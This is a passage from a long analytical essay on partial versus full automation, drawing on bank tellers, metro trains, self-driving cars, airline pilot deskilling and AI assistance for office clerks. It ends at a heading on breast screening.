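The balance did not last. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 550,000 tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2023, and it expects the number to keep falling. Over the same period, customers moved to banking by phone. In surveys by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the share of households with bank accounts that mainly used mobile banking rose from under 10% in 2015 to nearly half in 2023. Mergers and the financial crisis also closed branches, so phones don't explain the whole decline.

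By 2025, the bank teller case supported a narrower conclusion than it had in 2015, when readers could take it as evidence that automating part of a job protects the rest. Tellers kept their jobs while lower branch costs led banks to open more branches, but that ended when customers no longer needed a branch, a change that better cash machines would not have caused.

It is harder to say whether cash machines made this happen sooner. They accustomed customers to banking without a clerk, much as dial telephones accustomed callers to doing without an operator. But they also kept branches profitable, which gave banks less reason to look for a replacement.

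### Old layouts

In several of these cases, people adopted a new component and kept the arrangement that had suited the old one. American radio makers put transistors in large cabinets, and factory owners attached motors to overhead shafts. Working with the new component taught them how it behaved, but much less about what they could do without the cabinet or the shaft.

The carburettor is a partial exception. Its hybrid already contained the electronic controls that fuel injection also relies on, and the rest of the car could stay much the same. This may be why the evidence for learning is strongest in this case. A hybrid should help a firm most when it already contains the hard part of the new technology, and least when the gain comes from rearranging everything around that technology.

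The refund clerk's copilot gives the shop useful practice if the hard part of automating complaints is getting software to read messages accurately and apply the policy. But if most of the gain would come from a different process, such as sending a replacement as soon as a customer uploads a photograph, years of using the copilot to draft better replies will not prepare the shop for it.

### Memorable cases and unmeasured safety

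Kodak and BlackBerry are famous because they fell so far, while a firm that sold a hybrid for six years, learned from it and moved on gives people little to write about. Suarez and colleagues describe their own evidence from other industries as anecdotal. Defenders of hybrids also choose striking examples. INSEAD Knowledge's *Hybrid Technologies* notes that some of the most successful computer companies had made word processors, a step between the electric typewriter and the personal computer, but it doesn't count the word-processor makers that disappeared.

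An example of a successful hybrid can also later become an example of replacement. In 2015 *The Prius Approach* praised hybrid hard drives, which combined a spinning disk with solid-state memory. They were 2.5 times as fast as ordinary drives and cost 50% more, whereas fully solid-state drives were 3.5 times as fast but cost 850% more. Solid-state drives then became much cheaper and took over in laptops. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that old and new technologies sometimes coexist, so replacement is not always quick or universal, but coexistence rarely becomes a well-known business story.

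The population studies of carburettors and electric cars avoid much of this bias, though both come from one industry. They measure survival, sales and product performance, but not whether users could tell when the new technology was going wrong or what they could do about it. Better fuel injection, for instance, might be easier or harder for a local garage to repair. Researchers can use accident records to study the safety of driver assistance directly, which is possible for few other product hybrids.

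Steamships with sails kept a way to return to the old method. If the engine failed, the ship could still reach port, provided enough of the crew still knew how to sail. In the late 1880s large liners began to have two engines and two propellers, and their owners stopped fitting a working set of sails. If one engine broke down, the other could bring the ship in, so nobody on board had to stay in practice at sailing. This is safe as long as both engines are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A company that uses one copy of an AI model to check another has much less reason to assume that the two copies will fail independently.

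## Trains and cars: partial automation compared with driverless operation

Some metros have run without drivers since the early 1980s while others have kept them, and American cities now have driverless taxis on the same streets as cars whose drivers only supervise. Transport therefore allows partial and full automation to be compared doing the same work at the same time, which wasn't possible with telephones and carburettors. Good partial automation has often removed much of the reason to make metros driverless, whereas in cars it relies on a driver who may have stopped paying attention to the road.

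### Four grades of automatic train

Railway engineers sort metro lines into four grades of automation, which Bull explains in *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train*.

| Grade | What the equipment does | What staff on the train do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops a train that breaks a signal or speed limit | A driver does everything else | London's Piccadilly line |
| 2 | Drives between stations and stops at the platform | A driver closes the doors and takes over during disruption | London's Victoria line |
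| 3 | Also sets the train in motion | An attendant, who need not sit at the front, may work the doors and takes over during disruption | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| 4 | Everything, including during disruption | Nobody needs to be on board | Lille, Paris line 1 |

Bull complains that politicians say "driverless" without specifying whether they mean grade 3 or grade 4. The grades also describe what a line can do, which may differ from how its operator runs it. Community of Metros' *Research* found that some operators put an attendant on every train of a grade 4 line, for example to help passengers.

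### The Victoria line and Lille

The first part of the Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves. The person in the cab closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train ran to the next station. Other Tube trains at the time had a guard as well as a driver, so the new line needed half the usual crew. Automation doesn't fully explain the smaller crew, because London had removed the guards from its other lines by 2000, and most of those lines were still driven manually.

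Lille's metro opened in 1983 with small trains, new tunnels and stations, and no staff on board. The Victoria line's equipment could already drive a train fifteen years earlier, but Lille's designers also dealt with the other things a driver watches for. For example, they put doors along the platform edge to keep people from falling onto the track. They could do this cheaply because they had not yet built the stations.

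Full automation has since spread mostly through new lines. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from UITP, the international association of public transport operators, puts grade 4 lines at 2,279 km at the end of 2023. That was 11% of the world's metro length, up from 6% ten years earlier. Two-thirds of the grade 4 length was in Asia and the Pacific, where cities were building fastest. Lille, with 45 km, still had the tenth-longest automated network. Conversions of old lines are much rarer. In 2021, Bull could name only three cities that had converted lines, Paris, Nuremberg and Singapore, out of more than a hundred whose metros date from before 2000.

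### Converting Paris line 1

Line 1, the oldest metro line in Paris, had run at grade 2 since 1972. Its first unattended trains carried passengers almost forty years later, in November 2011. Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1* describes how RATP, the operator, converted the line without closing it.

RATP converted line 1 because the line was overcrowded and its equipment was old, and because line 14, which opened in 1998 as a new, unattended line, gave it a working model to copy. RATP slides published by the metro association ALAMYS (2012) show that line 1's automatic driving system dated from 1972 and needed renewal. RATP's board approved the project in April 2004.

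The conversion cost €600 million, including €400 million for new trains and €150 million for control and communications. Platform doors accounted for most of the rest but were the hardest part of the engineering. Builders had to raise and strengthen the platforms, pouring concrete at night and closing each station while it set. They then installed three doors a night. For over a year, old and new trains ran on the same track, so the old ones had to stop precisely enough to line up with the doors. RATP sent staff to London's Jubilee line, where drivers were stopping at platform doors by hand, and concluded that its old trains could stop accurately enough.

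Line 1 had about 250 drivers. RATP began talks with the unions in 2007 and offered to move drivers to other lines, retrain them for more senior jobs in the control centre or stations, or keep older drivers on until the conversion finished and then retire them. Intelligent Transport's *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* says the project's planners thought the economics were manageable but that success depended on relations with staff.

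RATP continued to oversee its trains after it removed the drivers. Controllers can see inside every carriage, and when a passenger presses an alarm, the relevant camera comes up. The train then continues to the next station, where staff can reach it. In the first months, teams stationed every four or five stops stood ready to rescue a stranded train. RATP also kept a way to drive the trains by hand when the automatic system fails.

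Good data on the results of such projects are scarce. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* collected figures from operators of 23 lines and estimated that unattended running could cut staff by 30% to 70%. How much money this saves depends on whether the remaining staff earn more. Two operators had estimated a return of 10% to 15% on their investment. Automated lines also seemed more reliable, but the study describes the data on this as limited. Operators that have spent hundreds of millions on automation may also be inclined to report good results.

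### Why London kept its drivers

In August 2020 Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Tube, wrote a business case for removing drivers that was later leaked. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reports that converting the whole network to grade 4 would cost over £7 billion. Extra revenue and lower running costs would recover about a fifth of that, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion.

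Much of the problem is that grade 2 already provides most of the benefit. According to Hawkins's summary of the document in *Driverless Trains on London Underground* (2020), the main gain from upgrading a line comes from ordinary automatic driving, with a driver still in the cab. The Victoria line runs 36 trains an hour at its busiest, or one every 100 seconds. RATP expected line 1 to manage one every 85 seconds, about 42 an hour. That is a sixth more, which is worth having on a crowded line, but TfL assumed that full automation would slow its trains, because platform doors and the devices that fill the gap beside a curved platform would lengthen every stop.

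The savings on staff were also doubtful. Many Tube tunnels are barely wider than the trains and have no walkway, so passengers can't easily leave a train that stops between stations. TfL thought it would still need an attendant on each train, and paying them would cancel most of the savings on drivers.

Platform doors would be expensive too. TfL's *Platform Edge Doors* estimates that fitting them to 107 platforms on the Central line would cost £371 million, about half of it to level and strengthen the platforms. That is roughly £3.5 million per platform, compared with about €1 million on Paris line 1. Some platforms can't have doors at present. At Turnham Green, for example, District and Piccadilly line trains can use the same platform, but their doors are in different places.

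London's unions have fought driverless trains for years. In BBC News' *TfL denies driverless Tube rain trial on London Underground* (2012), the leader of the RMT union predicted "a daily death trap". In 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, urged London to adopt driverless trains to avoid being "prisoners of the unions". Bull replies that attendants, signallers and control-room staff can also strike, so removing drivers would only change which workers can stop the trains.

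The project was too expensive even before any negotiation with the unions, so it is hard to blame them for the outcome. TfL had a motive to make the costs look high, because ministers were trying to impose the project as a condition of emergency funding. But the government's transport department led the next study, which according to CiTTi Magazine also concluded that conversion would cost billions of pounds a line. The mayor confirmed in 2024 that work had stopped.

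### Did automatic driving lead to driverless trains?

There is little evidence that nearly forty years of automatic driving on Paris Métro line 1 helped its conversion to driverless operation. RATP replaced the old control system entirely and learned to run unattended trains from line 14, which had never had drivers. Even the platform doors could have worked with manually driven trains, as they did on London's Jubilee line.

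In London, automatic driving with an operator still in the cab removed much of the reason to convert to driverless trains. TfL's document called the value of grade 4, which is unattended operation, "much weaker" than that of grades 1 and 2. AT&T's improvements to its manual switchboards may similarly have reduced the reason to replace them with automatic ones.

Equipment also ties an operator to its choice for decades. A UITP report quoted by International Railway Journal says that a conversion can pay for itself within ten years if the operator converts when the old trains and signals wear out. TfL's document puts the payback period for Paris line 1 at fifteen years. According to Enfield Dispatch, French managers told TfL that they could not have justified a conversion on the terms proposed for London. The Victoria line received new trains and signalling between about 2009 and 2012 and kept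 its drivers. Its few platforms and small fleet give it one of the better cases for conversion on the Tube, but its next natural opportunity may be thirty years away. TfL has been more careful with the Piccadilly line, whose new trains it can convert later.

Passengers may also prefer a mix of automation and staff. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on a self-driving Tube train, especially with a member of staff on board.

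### Levels of driving automation and the handover problem

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts cars into six levels of automation. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At level 1 the car controls either its speed or its steering, and at level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city in reasonable weather. A level 5 car would have no such limits.

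Levels 2 and 3 are the hybrids, and both rely on a person to take over after having little to do. At level 2 that person must also notice the problem, since the car may give no warning. Airline pilots who monitor an autopilot can lose track of the situation too, but they usually have more time to avoid a collision.

In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers took to resume control of a simulated car travelling at 70 miles an hour after a non-urgent request from the car. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At that speed a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. The United Nations rules for level 3 cars generally allow the driver ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself, which would be enough for most people in the experiment but not for the slowest. Drivers can also resume control before they are able to drive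 well. In another simulator study, published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

A metro avoids this problem because a train stopped in a tunnel is usually safe for several minutes, long enough for staff to reach it, whereas a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway may cause an accident.

### What Google saw on its cameras

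In 2012 Google had a car that could drive itself on freeways while a person supervised, and it considered selling the system. It lent cars to employees outside the project, who promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. In a public report in 2015, Google described one who turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, who ran the project, by then called Waymo, told Reuters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep. He said they found it hard to take over because they no longer knew what was happening around them.

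Google dropped the product and worked on cars that would never need the passenger's help. In 2014 it showed a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals.

The test was informal, and Waymo has an interest in telling the story, since its competitors sell the kind of system it abandoned. But the drivers had more reason to keep watching than ordinary customers do, because they had received a warning, were on camera and worked for the company whose product they were testing.

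### Driver assistance and crashes

Later studies found the same change in behaviour. In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed volunteers for a month. Those driving a Volvo that could steer and keep its distance from the car ahead were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged at the end of the month as at the start. The study was small, but it observed the same people over time, so it is fairly direct evidence that using the system reduced their attention.

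Inattentive drivers don't necessarily crash more, because the automation may prevent as many crashes as their inattention causes. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister institute, which analyses insurance claims, found no convincing evidence that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars prevented crashes, and no clear sign that it caused them. By contrast, automatic emergency braking, which acts when the driver fails to, roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front. Partial automation relies on the driver to act when the system fails, which demands much more of someone who has been watching an empty road for an hour.

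The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent almost three years investigating Autopilot, Tesla's original driver-assistance system. Its 2024 report covers 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. The agency concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers' attention, and Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings. The crashes show how the system fails, but not whether Teslas crash more often with it than without, because the agency lacked a reliable count of the miles customers had driven with it on.

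### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Tesla began selling Autopilot in 2015 and has improved its software using recordings from customers' cars. Its current system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is at level 2. Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier (Su Yang, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*). It started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and opened rides without monitors to the public in January 2026. It added the Cybercab, a car designed for this service, on 3 September 2026.

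Waymo does not sell driver-assistance systems. It opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now provides more than half a million rides a week in about fifteen American metropolitan areas.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Who produced the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | More than 270 million by June 2026 | About 2 million by the end of September 2026 | Each company |
| Robotaxis registered in Texas, June 2026 | 577 | 42 | Texas Department of Motor Vehicles |
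| Safety of driverless service | 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers | "Zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles by July 2026 | Each company |

Liu Xi (2026) reported the Texas figures in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* and added that only about twenty Teslas were then running without a monitor. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla's unsupervised miles have since grown from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by early September.

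Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to support a conclusion about injuries. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo chose that comparison, but insurance claims also show a reduction. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims from 25 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers would have had. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because average drivers would have had only about three in 270 million miles, given the American rate of roughly 1.2 per hundred million.

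Tesla's record is too short to show much about how safe its robotaxis are, with or without a monitor on board. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's claim without defining "notable". American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so an average driver would have a roughly even chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. Liu cites NHTSA data on 17 crashes in Tesla's Austin fleet between July 2025 and April 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. All 17 happened with a monitor on board, but without the fleet's mileage or the share of crashes that other drivers caused, the data don't give a useful crash rate.

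### California's freeway order

Crash counts also miss some kinds of danger. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that a Waymo had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they had continued after an earlier restriction and corrections in May. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not worsen its injury figures.

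Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued.

Waymo's cars can request advice from a remote worker, but this helps only if the car detects that something is wrong. With no driver on board, other people had to notice the pattern, and the state needed the authority to act on it. Both were true in California, though almost six months passed between the May incidents and the November order.

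EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the car while its commercial rides there are paused. Waymo has used such specialists from the beginning, so it also went through a hybrid stage. But its supervisors were trained employees whose job was to watch, whereas Tesla relied on customers making everyday trips.

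### Did driver assistance help?

The best argument for Tesla's route is the volume of data it collects. By Tesla's count, paying customers in nine European Union countries alone had driven more than 160 million kilometres with the supervised system by October 2026. This is close to workers training their own replacements. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) describes Tesla's bet that software trained on so much driving will spread to new cities faster than Waymo's. The growth of Tesla's driverless mileage since July is consistent with that, although any small fleet can quickly multiply in size.

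So far neither approach has an obvious lead. Tesla took a little over ten years to get from Autopilot to public rides without a monitor, and Google's project, which began in 2009, took between eleven and twelve. Tesla also started later, when cheap computing and better machine learning were available to everyone. In 2016 it promised that a car would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. It now promises unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

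Inattention may also make the data less useful. When a customer grabs the wheel, Tesla learns that the software probably made a mistake, but if the customer is reading a message and misses a mistake that happens to cause no harm, the recording looks like good driving. Trained supervisors should miss fewer of these mistakes, so a mile they supervise is probably more useful than a customer's, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

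Driver assistance has almost certainly made people more familiar with cars that steer themselves, and it brings Tesla revenue while its driverless service is small. It is less clear whether familiarity speeds up acceptance of driverless cars. Waymo's passengers became familiar with driverless cars by riding in them, and publicity about Autopilot crashes may have made other people more wary.

Any of several differences between Waymo and Tesla, apart from driver assistance, could explain Waymo's lead. Waymo's cars use detailed maps and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, while Tesla relies on cameras and goes without such maps to keep its cars cheap. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has covered Waymo's losses, and Waymo chose its first cities for their weather and wide roads. A better test would compare cars with the same sensors in the same cities, some running software trained with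 customers' data and some running software trained without it. Tesla could run that test, but it has little commercial reason to publish the result.

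## Studies of airline pilots after decades of autopilot

Unlike the ordinary motorists who supervise Tesla's software, airline pilots train for years and sit regular tests. They have also worked with capable autopilots for longer than almost any other profession has worked with a comparable machine. Experiments suggest that pilots keep their physical handling skills fairly well but lose some of the thinking skills needed to fly without automation. Airlines have nevertheless become far safer over the same decades, and they still put two pilots in the cockpit.

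### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mainly covers industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Taking over from automation requires practised manual control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and keeps correcting. An expert who has spent several years only watching becomes more like the beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

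Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have the same skill.

She also described what researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone running a plant by hand keeps an up-to-date picture of it in their head, made up of recent decisions and predictions about what will happen next. This picture takes time to build, so operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift. A person who has only been watching doesn't have it, and if they must act at once, they do so with very little information. The drivers in Google's 2012 test had the same difficulty.

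People are also bad at monitoring automated systems. In laboratory experiments, even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company automated a decision because the computer makes it faster and better, the operator can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable.

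Bainbridge's remedies included a period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and automatic shutdown where stopping is safe. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because they can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can control it.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings with different amounts of automation, beside a copilot who carried out instructions but offered no advice.

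The researchers tested hand-eye skill by turning off the autopilot, and then also the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Only two of the sixteen pilots ever practised with both turned off, but the group still flew fairly well. During arrivals without autopilot, they missed 15% of their speed targets by more than ten knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with so few pilots. They had more trouble in the rush of an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two manual settings.

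The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, something none of them practised at work. Only one finished without a significant error. Four read out a lower altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three went below the minimum height. The pilots lost track of where they were and what came next, although nearly all of them still knew how to tune the radio and reach the beacon. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this was "flat-out intellectual work".

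The researchers then made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Faulty reading | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned height or heading, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| Airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

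The pilots noticed problems much more easily than they dealt with them. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off thirteen times. Pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better, possibly because the courses covered only a few familiar faults.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds were off the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when it didn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. The researchers suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. This is plausible, but easily distracted pilots might have made more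 errors anyway.

The study also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so it can't show directly how much skill they had lost. In a 1971 experiment that did have a baseline, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

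Hand-flying skills fade somewhat. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann published a simulator test of 126 airline pilots, in which long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots make fewer landings, however, so automation may not be the only reason they lack practice. Casner and colleagues could have missed some loss of precision in their pilots because they counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned height.

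### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with two copilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One copilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

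The crew had lost very little at first. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the initial false speed readings lasted about a minute at most, and the engines and controls worked throughout. The copilots said aloud that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the relevant procedure. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither mentioned it. When the captain came back after about a minute and a half, the aircraft was already falling, and he had not seen what led to it.

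This closely fits Bainbridge's description of a sudden takeover. But it is a weaker example of deskilling than people often assume, because the problem was largely that the copilots had never acquired the skills they needed. They had received no in-flight training at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming.

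The BEA also found faults in the cockpit's design. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about it to the crew. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, which may have led the copilot to keep the nose up. By design, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it could go silent while the aircraft was still stalled.

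Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes could ice over and had begun to replace them. The first Air France aircraft to be refitted got the new model two days before the accident. The European regulator had reviewed earlier cases and decided not to require the change. Other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had also tended to treat the stall warning as false, but airlines did not change their training in time.

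In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Airways reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and said that they could have prevented the crash by acting earlier on probe icing and on inadequate pilot training. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found no certain causal link between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reports.

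### A much better safety record

Accidents like this one are very rare. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide faced about one death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell nearly fortyfold over the same decades in which computers took over most of the flying. Better engines, weather forecasts and collision warnings also contributed. But any accidents caused by lost skill have been too few to cancel out the gains.

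The industry also built institutions to limit the loss of skill. Airline pilots take simulator tests, usually every six months, and can lose their right to fly if they fail. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976, and pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. After Air France 447 and another stall accident in 2009, American regulators required airlines to train pilots in full stalls, with a 2019 deadline.

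Regulators also advise airlines to let pilots fly by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged hand-flying when conditions allow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued similar advice the same year. In 2022 the FAA issued more detailed guidance, recommending that airlines have a policy on manual flying and give pilots opportunities to practise it in training and on ordinary flights. EASA is also changing its rules for simulators to match each device to the tasks it is used to teach, according to Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification'*.

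It is less clear how well the advice works. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. The advice also only partly fits the evidence. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director gets some practice at steering but very little at working out where the aircraft is, which was the bigger weakness in Casner's study.

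### From five people to two

In the 1940s and 1950s a long-haul airliner might carry two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Better voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and navigation equipment that worked without the stars or ground beacons replaced the navigator. Automatic monitoring of engines and other systems then took over most of the engineer's work. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new generation of airliners safely. The 747-400, which the pilots in Casner's study flew, entered service in 1989 with a cockpit crew of two, one fewer than earlier 747s.

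The crew has stayed at two ever since, although airliners have been able to land themselves in suitable conditions since the 1960s. More recently, an Airbus A350 taxied, took off and landed by itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls, according to FLYER.

Manufacturers have proposed a smaller step, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots awake at the controls, and concluded that nobody can yet sufficiently demonstrate that it would be. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, explain the main reasons:

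- **Illness.** In one simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated. Sensors can't yet match this, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
- **Drowsiness.** A pilot alone on a quiet flight may become tired or bored, and cabin crew looking in occasionally could miss it.
- **Waking up.** A sleeping pilot can take up to 35 minutes to recover full mental performance, and in an emergency is unlikely to wait that long before helping.
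- **Checking.** In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned.
- **Toilet breaks.** The researchers tested periods of two and a half hours alone, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average.

The researchers found the case unproven rather than impossible to make, because the manufacturers had not given them details of all their planned equipment. Rutten and colleagues also expected little economic gain under current limits on pilots' working hours. Unions oppose the idea outright, and ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* calls it "cost-cutting sold as innovation". The unions have jobs to protect, but EASA's researchers, who don't share that interest, reached a similar conclusion about the current cockpit.

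EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in ordinary two-pilot flights first. Partial automation could still lead to smaller crews, because airlines will collect the evidence for removing a pilot while both are on board. But each improvement also makes two-pilot flying safer, which raises the standard that one pilot and a machine must meet. No airline industry developed without autopilots, so nobody can say whether pilotless airliners would have arrived sooner without them.

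Rules can also change to require larger crews. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. The agency cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions, reports Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*.

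### What an office could copy

The refund clerk has an advantage over a pilot because she can usually stop and think. A complaint can wait until tomorrow, and the shop can often reverse a bad refund, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had less than a minute before the aircraft left the conditions it could safely fly in. In most other ways she is worse off. A pilot works beside a second pilot who checks the first one's actions, has an exact height and speed to aim for, and may fly the same type of aircraft for years. The clerk works alone, her supplier may change the AI model several times a year, and she may never find out that she approved a mistake.

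The difference between handling skills and thinking skills probably carries over to office work, though the pilot studies can't prove it. A clerk who has stopped writing apologies may still be able to write one. She is more likely to lose the habit of piecing together what happened from the customer's message, the order and the policy, which she also needs to catch the AI agent's mistakes. Studies of doctors and programmers test this more directly.

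Maintaining that habit takes less equipment in a shop than in aviation. An airline simulator can cost more than ten million dollars, but a shop can give clerks old complaints to settle without AI and slip known errors into the agent's summaries. The errors should vary, because Casner's pilots seemed to gain little from practising familiar faults. Four days of this a year would take less than 2% of a clerk's working time. Getting employers to pay for it is harder, because a shop's competitors can skip the training and undercut it, whereas every airline has to train its pilots. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes the same long-standing cost problem in armed forces, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

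Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice from real faults. Suppose the shop spends £10,000 a year on exercises. If the agent makes 100 serious mistakes a year, the exercises cost £100 per mistake. If the agent improves until it makes only two, they cost £5,000 per mistake. A manager looking for savings will then find the exercises hard to defend, although the clerks now have almost no other way to stay in practice.

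## Breast screening: randomised trials of handing reading to AI

Breast screening programmes eventually learn which of the women they cleared had cancer, so researchers can count the cancers that a new workflow misses. A Swedish trial tested a hybrid workflow of AI and radiologists on more than 100,000 women and found that AI could replace nearly half of the radiologists' readings without a large rise in missed cancers. The trial is the best evidence so far that a hybrid can prepare the way for safe automation, although no country appears to have removed the last human reader.

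### Two readers for every scan

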